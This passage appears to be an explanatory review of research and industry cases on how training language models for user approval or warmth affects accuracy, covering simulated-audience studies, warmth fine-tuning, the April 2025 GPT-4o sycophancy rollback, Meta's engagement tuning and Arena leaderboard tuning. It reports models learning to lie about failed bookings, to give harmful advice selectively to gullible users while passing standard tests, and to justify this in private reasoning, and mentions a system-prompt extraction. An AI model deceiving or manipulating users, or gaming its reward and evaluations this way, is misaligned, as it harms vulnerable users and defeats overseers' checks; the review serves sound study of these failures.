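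El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. Performance again improved, but false claims changed much less consistently. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18% across both models and both training methods, compared with 29% for the first audience. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, whereas it had risen by 25% for the first audience. For Qwen's social media posts, training on choices alone reduced disinformation by 12%, while adding the comments raised it by 77%. Populist language, which isn't a measure of factual accuracy, rose for both audiences.

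In 925 comparisons between pitches by the original and trained Llama models, real people chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time. This shows that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to real people. It is less clear whether real buyers would also have rewarded the false claims, because they can look things up and complain when a product disappoints them. The experiment gives some support to the view that competition for approval can increase falsehood, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model, the task and the audience.

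### When only a few users can be swayed

The simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* voted together, so the model learned what suited the majority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model can tell its users apart. Carroll also worked on the critique of the QuALITY experiment, in which he and his co-authors accept that training on feedback can reward misleading people, and regard user feedback as a different case from annotator feedback.

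Williams and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already been through safety training. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which suits thumbs-up data because it learns from single positive or negative ratings and doesn't need pairs of answers. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models. The researchers kept its best-rated and worst-rated conversations and trained it to make the first kind more likely and the second less likely.

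The clearest test of truthfulness involved bookings. The user asked the model to reserve a table or a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave lower ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of making one. In other conversations, it learned to endorse extreme political views or to tell a transplant patient that skipping a dose of medication was fine. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, it also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

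In those runs, the model could win good ratings from every user by harmful means. The researchers then reduced the share of such users in therapy-like conversations to as little as 2%. A short memory at the start of each conversation described the user as either independent or gullible. The trained model behaved well with nearly everyone and gave harmful advice to the few who would reward it. When a chef described as independent confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife, the model praised him for facing the problem. When the same message came from a chef described as gullible, the model told him that his staff and wife were weak and that he should assert himself.

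Disapproval from the other 98% of users doesn't protect this minority if the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose a harmful endorsement gets a reward of 1 from a user who can be swayed and −1 from anyone else. If the model can't distinguish them, the average reward for endorsing is −0.96, so training discourages it. If the memory shows which users can be swayed, the reward for endorsing is 1 in their conversations, so training encourages it there. Williams and colleagues found that, when half of the users could be swayed, a model could also recognise them by arbitrary traits or small differences in the opening message, though sometimes less reliably.

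Ordinary tests mostly missed the change. The table gives scores on two standard sycophancy tests and one for toxic language, where higher is worse.

| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users can be swayed | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% can be swayed | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
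| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the untrained one. The tests didn't include the user descriptions that triggered its harmful behaviour, just as they included no failed bookings to lie about. Even a test with a realistic mixture of users would hardly have shown the problem, because a model that is sycophantic with 14% of ordinary users and with every user in the vulnerable 2% has an overall rate below 16%.

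Adding safety data improved the scores but removed little of the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. In the preprint, Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before replying, and its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but the results were uneven. In the booking task, this filter stopped the model from lying about bookings. Training still rewarded the model for hiding the error, and it learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by warning someone interested in a film festival that subtitles are tiring.

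The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers set the users' preferences through prompts, including the swayable users' approval of harmful answers. In the main experiment, the memory also described these users' weakness openly. The results show that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real users rate answers this way or how easily a model could recognise them. Williams and colleagues point out that a test on real people would be costly and might be unethical, since it would mean repeatedly releasing a model that was learning to harm them.

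### Real and simulated approval

The experiments differ in how closely their training signals resemble the approval that developers collect.

| Experiment | Source of approval in training | Type of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | Reward model trained on recruited judges' verdicts | Annotator |
| QuALITY, general reward, including the rerun | Reward model trained on people's votes between answers | Closer to user |
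| APPS programs | Two unit tests | Imitation of annotators |
| SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 | Published preference data | Varies |
| Shopping assistant | Ratings of immediate satisfaction, from an unstated source | Resembles user |
| Sales, elections and social media | GPT-4o-mini playing readers | Simulated audience |
| Therapy, bookings, advice and politics | Language models playing users | Simulated user |

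The QuALITY experiments have the clearest link to real people's judgements, and they give opposite results depending largely on whether the reward model was given the story. The general reward model is hard to classify because it was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, as a product's users do. Wen and colleagues used it to score arguments about passages those voters had never read.

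None of the experiments trained a model on ratings from a real product's users. The most alarming results about user feedback come from simulated people, whose preferences the researchers chose. Those results also don't necessarily apply to feedback from annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. It has much more information about a user, from their messages and stored memories.

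## Whether a warm manner can be separated from accuracy

People may like an answer because it is warm. If warmth makes a model less accurate, any signal that rewards warmth will also reduce accuracy, even if nobody prefers false answers to true ones. Suppose half of a model's drafts are warm, and that warm drafts contain a mistake 20% of the time and plain drafts 12% of the time. If a reward model always scores warm drafts above plain ones, choosing the highest-scoring of four drafts (best-of-4) returns a warm one 94% of the time and raises the overall error rate from 16% to 19.5%. If warm and plain drafts were equally accurate, the same selection would not change the error rate.

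### Five models trained to be warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the main test. It defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions, so that it seems trustworthy, friendly and sociable. The researchers measured warmth with SocioT Warmth, which uses GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how much more likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer than the originals.

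The training data came from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 answers in them to be more caring and informal and to validate the user's feelings, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites by hand. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the warm answers: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama.

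Each model answered questions in its own words before and after this training. The test used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and 125 from Disinfo, a set about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded the responses against the known answers. In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model or a false belief.

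| Questions | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |
| All four sets, adjusted average | 7.43 |
| User admires or defers to the model | 5.24 |
| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the set, so an extra 7 percentage points is a large increase. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study cites the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one wrote that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

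Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point rise, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user stated no belief. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), puts the rise at 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one, so the false belief accounts for about 3.4 points. The smaller Llama model's error rate barely changed on plain questions but rose 5.2 points when the user was mistaken. Mistral-Small's rise was slightly smaller when the user was mistaken than when they gave no opinion.

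### How large the loss is

The paper's abstract gives the rise in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43 points. The preprint breaks the results down by model and by what the user added to the question. Averaged over the four question sets, the gaps run from 0.25 points to 27.5 points, with the largest for Qwen-32b when a sad user states a false belief. Only about a third of the gaps reach 10 points, and nearly all of those are for Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. Most of GPT-4o's gaps are between 2 and 8 points.

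The abstract's range therefore describes the worst-affected models and the hardest conditions, as does the phrase "up to 30% less accurate", which Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) used to announce the study. For plain questions, 7 points is a better guide, although the gap varied widely between models, from 15.1 points for Mistral-Small and 9.7 for Qwen-32b to under 5 for the other three.

The effect of sadness also varied by model. On questions without a false belief, it widened the gap for Qwen-32b and both Llama models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

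### Other explanations for the loss

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training data, so Ibrahim and colleagues first checked for a general loss of ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The other models seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation, a change that did not show up on standard benchmarks.

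The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so weakened safety training probably isn't the cause. That result may not hold for other models. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that similar warmth training made two of four small models easier to talk into harmful answers.

The researchers excluded refusals from their results, except on Disinfo. According to the preprint, the two Llama models declined about 5% of MedQA questions before warmth training and less than 1% after it. If the extra questions they answered after training were unusually hard, some of the rise in these models' medical errors comes from attempting them.

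Length explains very little of the accuracy gap. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers were slightly more often wrong. But adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

In the most informative control, cold fine-tuning, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than the original models'. The cold models' rates were consistently lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

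According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, which strengthens this control. If the warm rewrite had garbled the facts, the cold models would have learned from garbled facts too, yet they didn't get worse. But the two styles differ in more than warmth. The instructions for the cold style asked for efficient, clear information, and the larger Llama became more accurate after training on cold answers. Some of the accuracy gap between warm and cold models may therefore come from directness helping the cold ones.

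The researchers also used a system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the conversation) to ask three of the models to be warm, instead of training them to be. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did with training. In the preprint, the prompt raised the larger Llama's accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points, but lowered it by 3.7 points when a sad user held a false belief. Qwen-32b lost 4.1 and 10.3 points in the same two conditions.

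The study trained models to imitate rewritten answers instead of using an approval signal. This makes it a cleaner test of the effect of a warm manner, but it can't show how much warmth approval training adds, or whether the other rewards a developer uses in training would make up for the lost accuracy. All five models date from 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare.

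### Training on the original answers

Cold fine-tuning does not test the effect of training a model on the same conversations without rewriting them. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three models of about 8 billion parameters and a larger sample of 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained one copy of each model on the original answers and another on warm rewrites. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models, calculated from their published scores.

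| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on either the original or the warm answers lowered scores by about 6 points on average. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. That is a reasonable reading for their own models, but it doesn't explain why the Oxford study's cold models did so well after training on the same conversations as the warm models.

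The two studies may have measured different kinds of damage. Shi and colleagues tested only small models and used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. In the Oxford study, only the smallest model's score fell much on a multiple-choice test, and the researchers didn't train a cold version of that model. Training on the original answers may itself have reduced accuracy, by teaching newer models to imitate an early version of ChatGPT. Researchers could settle this by training the larger models on the original answers and asking them the Oxford questions in free text. If their error rates also rose by about 7 points, warmth would not be the cause.

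Shi and colleagues also cast doubt on SocioT Warmth. When people compared two answers for empathy, its scores matched their choices only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance. Empathy and warmth aren't quite the same, and the Oxford researchers also had human ratings, so their models probably did become warmer, but the score is a poor guide to how much.

### Warmth and agreement inside a model

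Developers who want a warm but honest model need to know how closely the two traits are linked. Researchers can test this by steering, which changes a model's behaviour as it runs by shifting its internal activations in a chosen direction. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered a Llama 2 model away from sycophancy. Its sycophancy score fell from 85 to 46, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5.

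Adding warmth back in the usual way raised the warmth score only to 30. It reached 43 when the researchers first adjusted the warmth and sycophancy directions so that moving along one didn't affect the other. Sycophancy was 51.5 in both cases. So the traits overlapped, and separating them recovered about half of the lost warmth. However, Llama 2 is an old model, and other language models wrote the examples used to find the warmth direction. If the warm examples tended to agree with the user, that alone would make the two directions overlap.

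Other parts of a likeable manner seem easier to separate from accuracy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering a Qwen model's agreement with false claims had no effect on how much it praised the user. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.32 between how sycophantic and how empathetic people found a chatbot, so each rating explains only about 10% of the variation in the other.

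### Attempts to get both

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Shi and colleagues tried something close to the second idea, with 4,803 examples on subjects similar to those in their tests, including mathematics, medicine and emotional support. In one version of the set every answer was warm, while in the other the tone was direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm with people in distress.

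With warm answers throughout, average accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA fell by less than 1 point. The drop may have been small partly because the training did little to make the models warmer. Their scores on CounselBench, a test of replies to mental-health questions, changed by an average of −0.05 on a five-point scale, compared with +0.6 after the earlier warm training. Shi and colleagues' other measures of empathy mostly rose somewhat, so the training did have some effect.

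Warm answers also made the models less honest under pressure. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pushed to, the average score fell from 50% to 35%. With varied tone it was 52%, but scores on the three knowledge tests were about 2 points lower. Varied tone also left the models highly sycophantic. The Llama model resisted the user's view in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%.

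Shi and colleagues then trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that came mainly from another language model's ratings of its empathy. The reward also included a rating of accuracy, but the judge had no correct answers to check against. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to rewarding warmth directly. The CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. TruthfulQA didn't change, and MedQA rose by 2 points. This was a single run on one small model, so the result is suggestive at best.

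Prompts gave more encouraging results. The table compares a plain prompt, one that told the model to act like the user's closest friend, and one that put accuracy first and allowed warmth where appropriate.

| Model and prompt | CounselBench (1 to 5) | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, plain | 3.7 | 82.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, close friend | 4.3 | 80.9% | 62.0% | 73.2% |
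| GPT-4o mini, accuracy first | 3.8 | 85.3% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 3.5 | 74.3% | 66.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, close friend | 4.7 | 57.9% | 69.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy first | 3.8 | 79.9% | 68.0% | 58.6% |

The prompt that put accuracy first made both models a little more empathetic than the plain prompt did, with almost no loss of accuracy. The close-friend prompt added much more empathy but usually reduced accuracy, sometimes severely. Some of GPT-4o mini's loss on TriviaQA may come from wording, because the test required an exact match. Still, the pattern suggests that a model can be made moderately warmer with little loss of accuracy, but that the loss is large when it is made much warmer.

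The large laboratories also train their models' character. OpenAI aims for models that are "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic for a "warm relationship" with users. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the exact methods as opaque, so outsiders mostly have to judge the finished models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A simulated user put pressure on each model over ten turns. A language model then read the conversation and gave it separate scores for sycophancy and for failures to respond properly to the user's feelings. Sycophancy here includes undue praise and one-sided advice as well as agreement with false claims.

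Without special instructions, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations that tested for sycophancy. In the conversations that tested for support, seven of them failed to support the user at most 5.5% of the time. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model and also the coldest, failing to support the user 26.4% of the time. A prompt to prioritise accuracy made every model less sycophantic but colder. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures of support rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

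Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four of the models. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, to 24.9% in Gemini and 8.2% in GPT-6-Astra, without making any of the four colder than they were without special instructions. The researchers had tuned this prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even on their test, it left 5 to 18 points more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt did.

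## What happened when products were tuned on user reactions

Some companies train models on their users' reactions, and a few have described the results. They mostly report whether people liked or used a product more, so their accounts contain more evidence about likeability than about factual accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT by separately testing many small changes to training and then combining them in one new model. In April 2025 it combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

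OpenAI then ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, along with safety tests that focused on malicious users, and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to two versions of a product. The automated test results were generally good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said it felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favorable results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

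The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and usage. These are much the same kinds of approval that the new reward had trained the model to get. If users like flattery, a flattering model scores well in both training and the test.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt in response on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

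*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users who tried the new version, known internally as HH, preferred its responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

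### Several changes at once

OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may together have made the model sycophantic. The company believes they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift. It has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

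Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account includes a comparison of the same model trained with and without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI may have results from a similar comparison, since it tests changes separately, but it hasn't published them.

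The system prompt is another possible cause. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback. The earlier ones included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." An instruction like that could make a model more agreeable without any change to its training. OpenAI says its change to the prompt removed much of the harm. It then replaced the model too, so it evidently didn't think the prompt was the whole problem.

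The rollback also did not take user feedback out of ChatGPT. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers. ChatGPT showed users these pairs millions of times a day. OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe.

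The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Both HH and GG had probably learned from user feedback, so comparing them can't show what that feedback does to a model.

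If OpenAI's assessment is right, other rewards can limit the influence of user approval, but the balance between them is easily upset. Each of the company's changes looked harmless, and its measurements did not detect the problem.

### Flattery and factual error

Neither of OpenAI's reports gives a factual error rate for the update. The complaints were mainly about praise and validation. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". That reply shows poor judgement, but it isn't a factual claim that can be checked. The good results on automated tests suggest that the model had kept its abilities, but they don't rule out more mistakes in conversation, since the warm models in the Oxford study made more mistakes while mostly keeping their benchmark scores.

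ChatGPT told some users falsehoods that spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits. Users may be pleased to hear false claims like these. But HH was available for only a few days, and these cases can't show how common such answers were or which part of training produced them.

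Only the Journal's article has evidence about ability. Before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI trained some versions of the model heavily on user signals. Users liked these versions much more, but the versions scored little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. These results don't show a decline in ability, and tests of reasoning don't measure how often a model agrees with a mistaken user.

Approval can also influence a model through a company's business targets. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*,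 OpenAI has since said that it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth in mind.

### A social chatbot tuned for engagement

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of tuning a product for its users. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People use these characters mostly for entertainment and company, so engagement is a more reasonable goal for them than for a medical assistant.

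Meta released eight versions after the public launch in July 2024 and ran a week-long A/B test of each. It measured the breadth of engagement (how regularly users were active) and its depth (how much the active users did). The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. According to the paper's introduction, seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but the figures in its appendix show that six did.

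The main reward came from annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. In a small study, those two predictions mostly agreed with the annotator-based reward about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still decided against using them directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

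- **Delayed feedback.** Users often don't rate a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs therefore favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- **Friendly endings.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes. The reward then credits the pleasantries, just as hearts in Meta's assistant often marked a friendly goodbye.
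- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses. If 90% of ratings were positive in romantic role play and 60% in image generation, a reward model could predict many ratings by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer.
- **Earlier mood.** The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user already seemed. A delighted user may reward a poor answer, and an annoyed one may ignore a good one.

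The paper gives no figures for these biases. They arise from when and why people click, so they could mislead a developer even if its users all value accuracy and have no preference for agreement. Meta kept the predictions of thumbs-ups and further messages, but used them only to help rank drafts when selecting examples for fine-tuning.

### Version 12

The project's clearest failure was version 12. Before each release, Meta checked how often its reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's, using conversations with the public and with its own staff and contractors.

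| Version | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

The reward model scored version 12 as the best yet for ordinary users, but those users engaged with it slightly less deeply than before (95% confidence interval for the fall: 0.2% to 5.6%). Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation, in which training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. That reward model had learned mainly from annotators, so the failure isn't direct evidence against using users' clicks as feedback.

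Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 12 stands out more for its result on internal traffic, where the reward model preferred the old version. A large gap between the win rates on user and internal traffic may therefore be a better warning than a high win rate, although one failure is too little evidence to establish a rule.

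Another of Meta's experiments suggests that removing the reward for a behavior may not stop it from increasing. The researchers removed all emoji from answers before the reward model scored them, so emoji could not raise the score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. Nie and colleagues think the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations. Agreement with users could increase in the same way.

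### Knowledge scores across versions

Meta also ran standard benchmarks on most versions. The table compares three of them with Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size.

| Benchmark | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.3% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 26.5% | 39.3% | 44.2% | 46.7% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 35.4% | 50.5% | 58.7% | 68.0% |
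| HumanEval (programming) | 63.4% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.2% | 66.6% | 55.8% | 86.0% |

Knowledge scores rose while Meta was tuning the model for engagement, so knowledge and engagement can improve together. Version 14 slightly outscored the general-purpose model on MMLU but did worse on the other four tests. It was 30 points behind on MBPP, where scores had fallen from a peak of 70% in version 8. Meta published no benchmark scores for version 15.

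Meta mixed in general training data from Llama 3.1 to keep these scores up, so they reflect both that data and the engagement tuning, and their rise isn't evidence that engagement tuning improves knowledge. The benchmarks also consist of exam questions and programming tasks, and the paper has no measure of how often a character told its users something false or went along with their mistakes.

Another of its measures, the share of answers that avoided a preachy tone, rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11. Most users would welcome fewer lectures, but a firm correction can also sound preachy, so this measure can't show whether the model stopped moralising or stopped correcting people.

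### Models tuned for a public vote

Developers also tune models for people who aren't their customers, such as voters on Chatbot Arena. The site, whose votes supplied data for several of the studies above, publishes a ranking of models, and a high place brings publicity. In spring 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When Meta released the official version, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well in the voting.

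LMArena, which runs the site, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its rules. *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that the released version placed well behind the leading models once LMArena had ranked it too. Tuning for votes had evidently made people like the model much more. None of these accounts compares the two versions' factual accuracy.

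Developers can also tune for votes by choosing among versions of a model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could publish their best result and withhold the rest. This is best-of-N applied to whole models instead of single answers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor that had entered its own models.

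Picking the top scorer rewards luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, a gap well within the margin of error. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097. A 38-point gap on the Arena's scale means the higher-ranked model should win about 55% of votes between the two.

The size of the benefit from luck is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, enough to turn an even contest into a 51.6% win rate, and says the gain fades as new votes come in. It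 also says its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

For factual accuracy, the real differences between versions matter more than luck. LMArena argues that any substantial rise in score must come from a better model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it says that testing is "a positive thing" if it helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Whether this helps accuracy depends on what the voters prefer. Fradkin and colleagues found that Arena voters valued accuracy above any feature of style but barely penalised small errors. Selecting models by vote should therefore remove those that are often badly wrong, but do much less to separate good models from slightly better ones.

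Singh and colleagues also measured what a model gains from training on Arena data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with a Llama model on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
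| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. The small losses on MMLU are weak evidence of harm, because the copy with the most Arena data lost less than the one with a moderate amount, and because the Arena examples replaced examples of mathematics, code and other tasks. LMArena points out that this test used a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so it can't show how far the same training would raise a model in the real rankings.

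### Rankings that adjust for style

The Arena's operators have tried to separate what a model says from how it says it. Their method, called style control, comes from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, first published in August 2024. It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z$$

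Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is how much that difference affects votes. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a z of 0.02 when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 20 and 40. The method also covers headings, bold text and lists, each with its own γ.

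Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time, a log-odds of about 0.4, and its longer answers account for 0.3 of that. If both models' answers were the same length, it would win only about 53% of the time. In the real rankings, length had by far the largest effect. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

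In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, using a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun. In the adjusted rankings, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

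Other public rankings make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that corrects for length, formatting and loading time, since people may rate an answer lower because it was slow.

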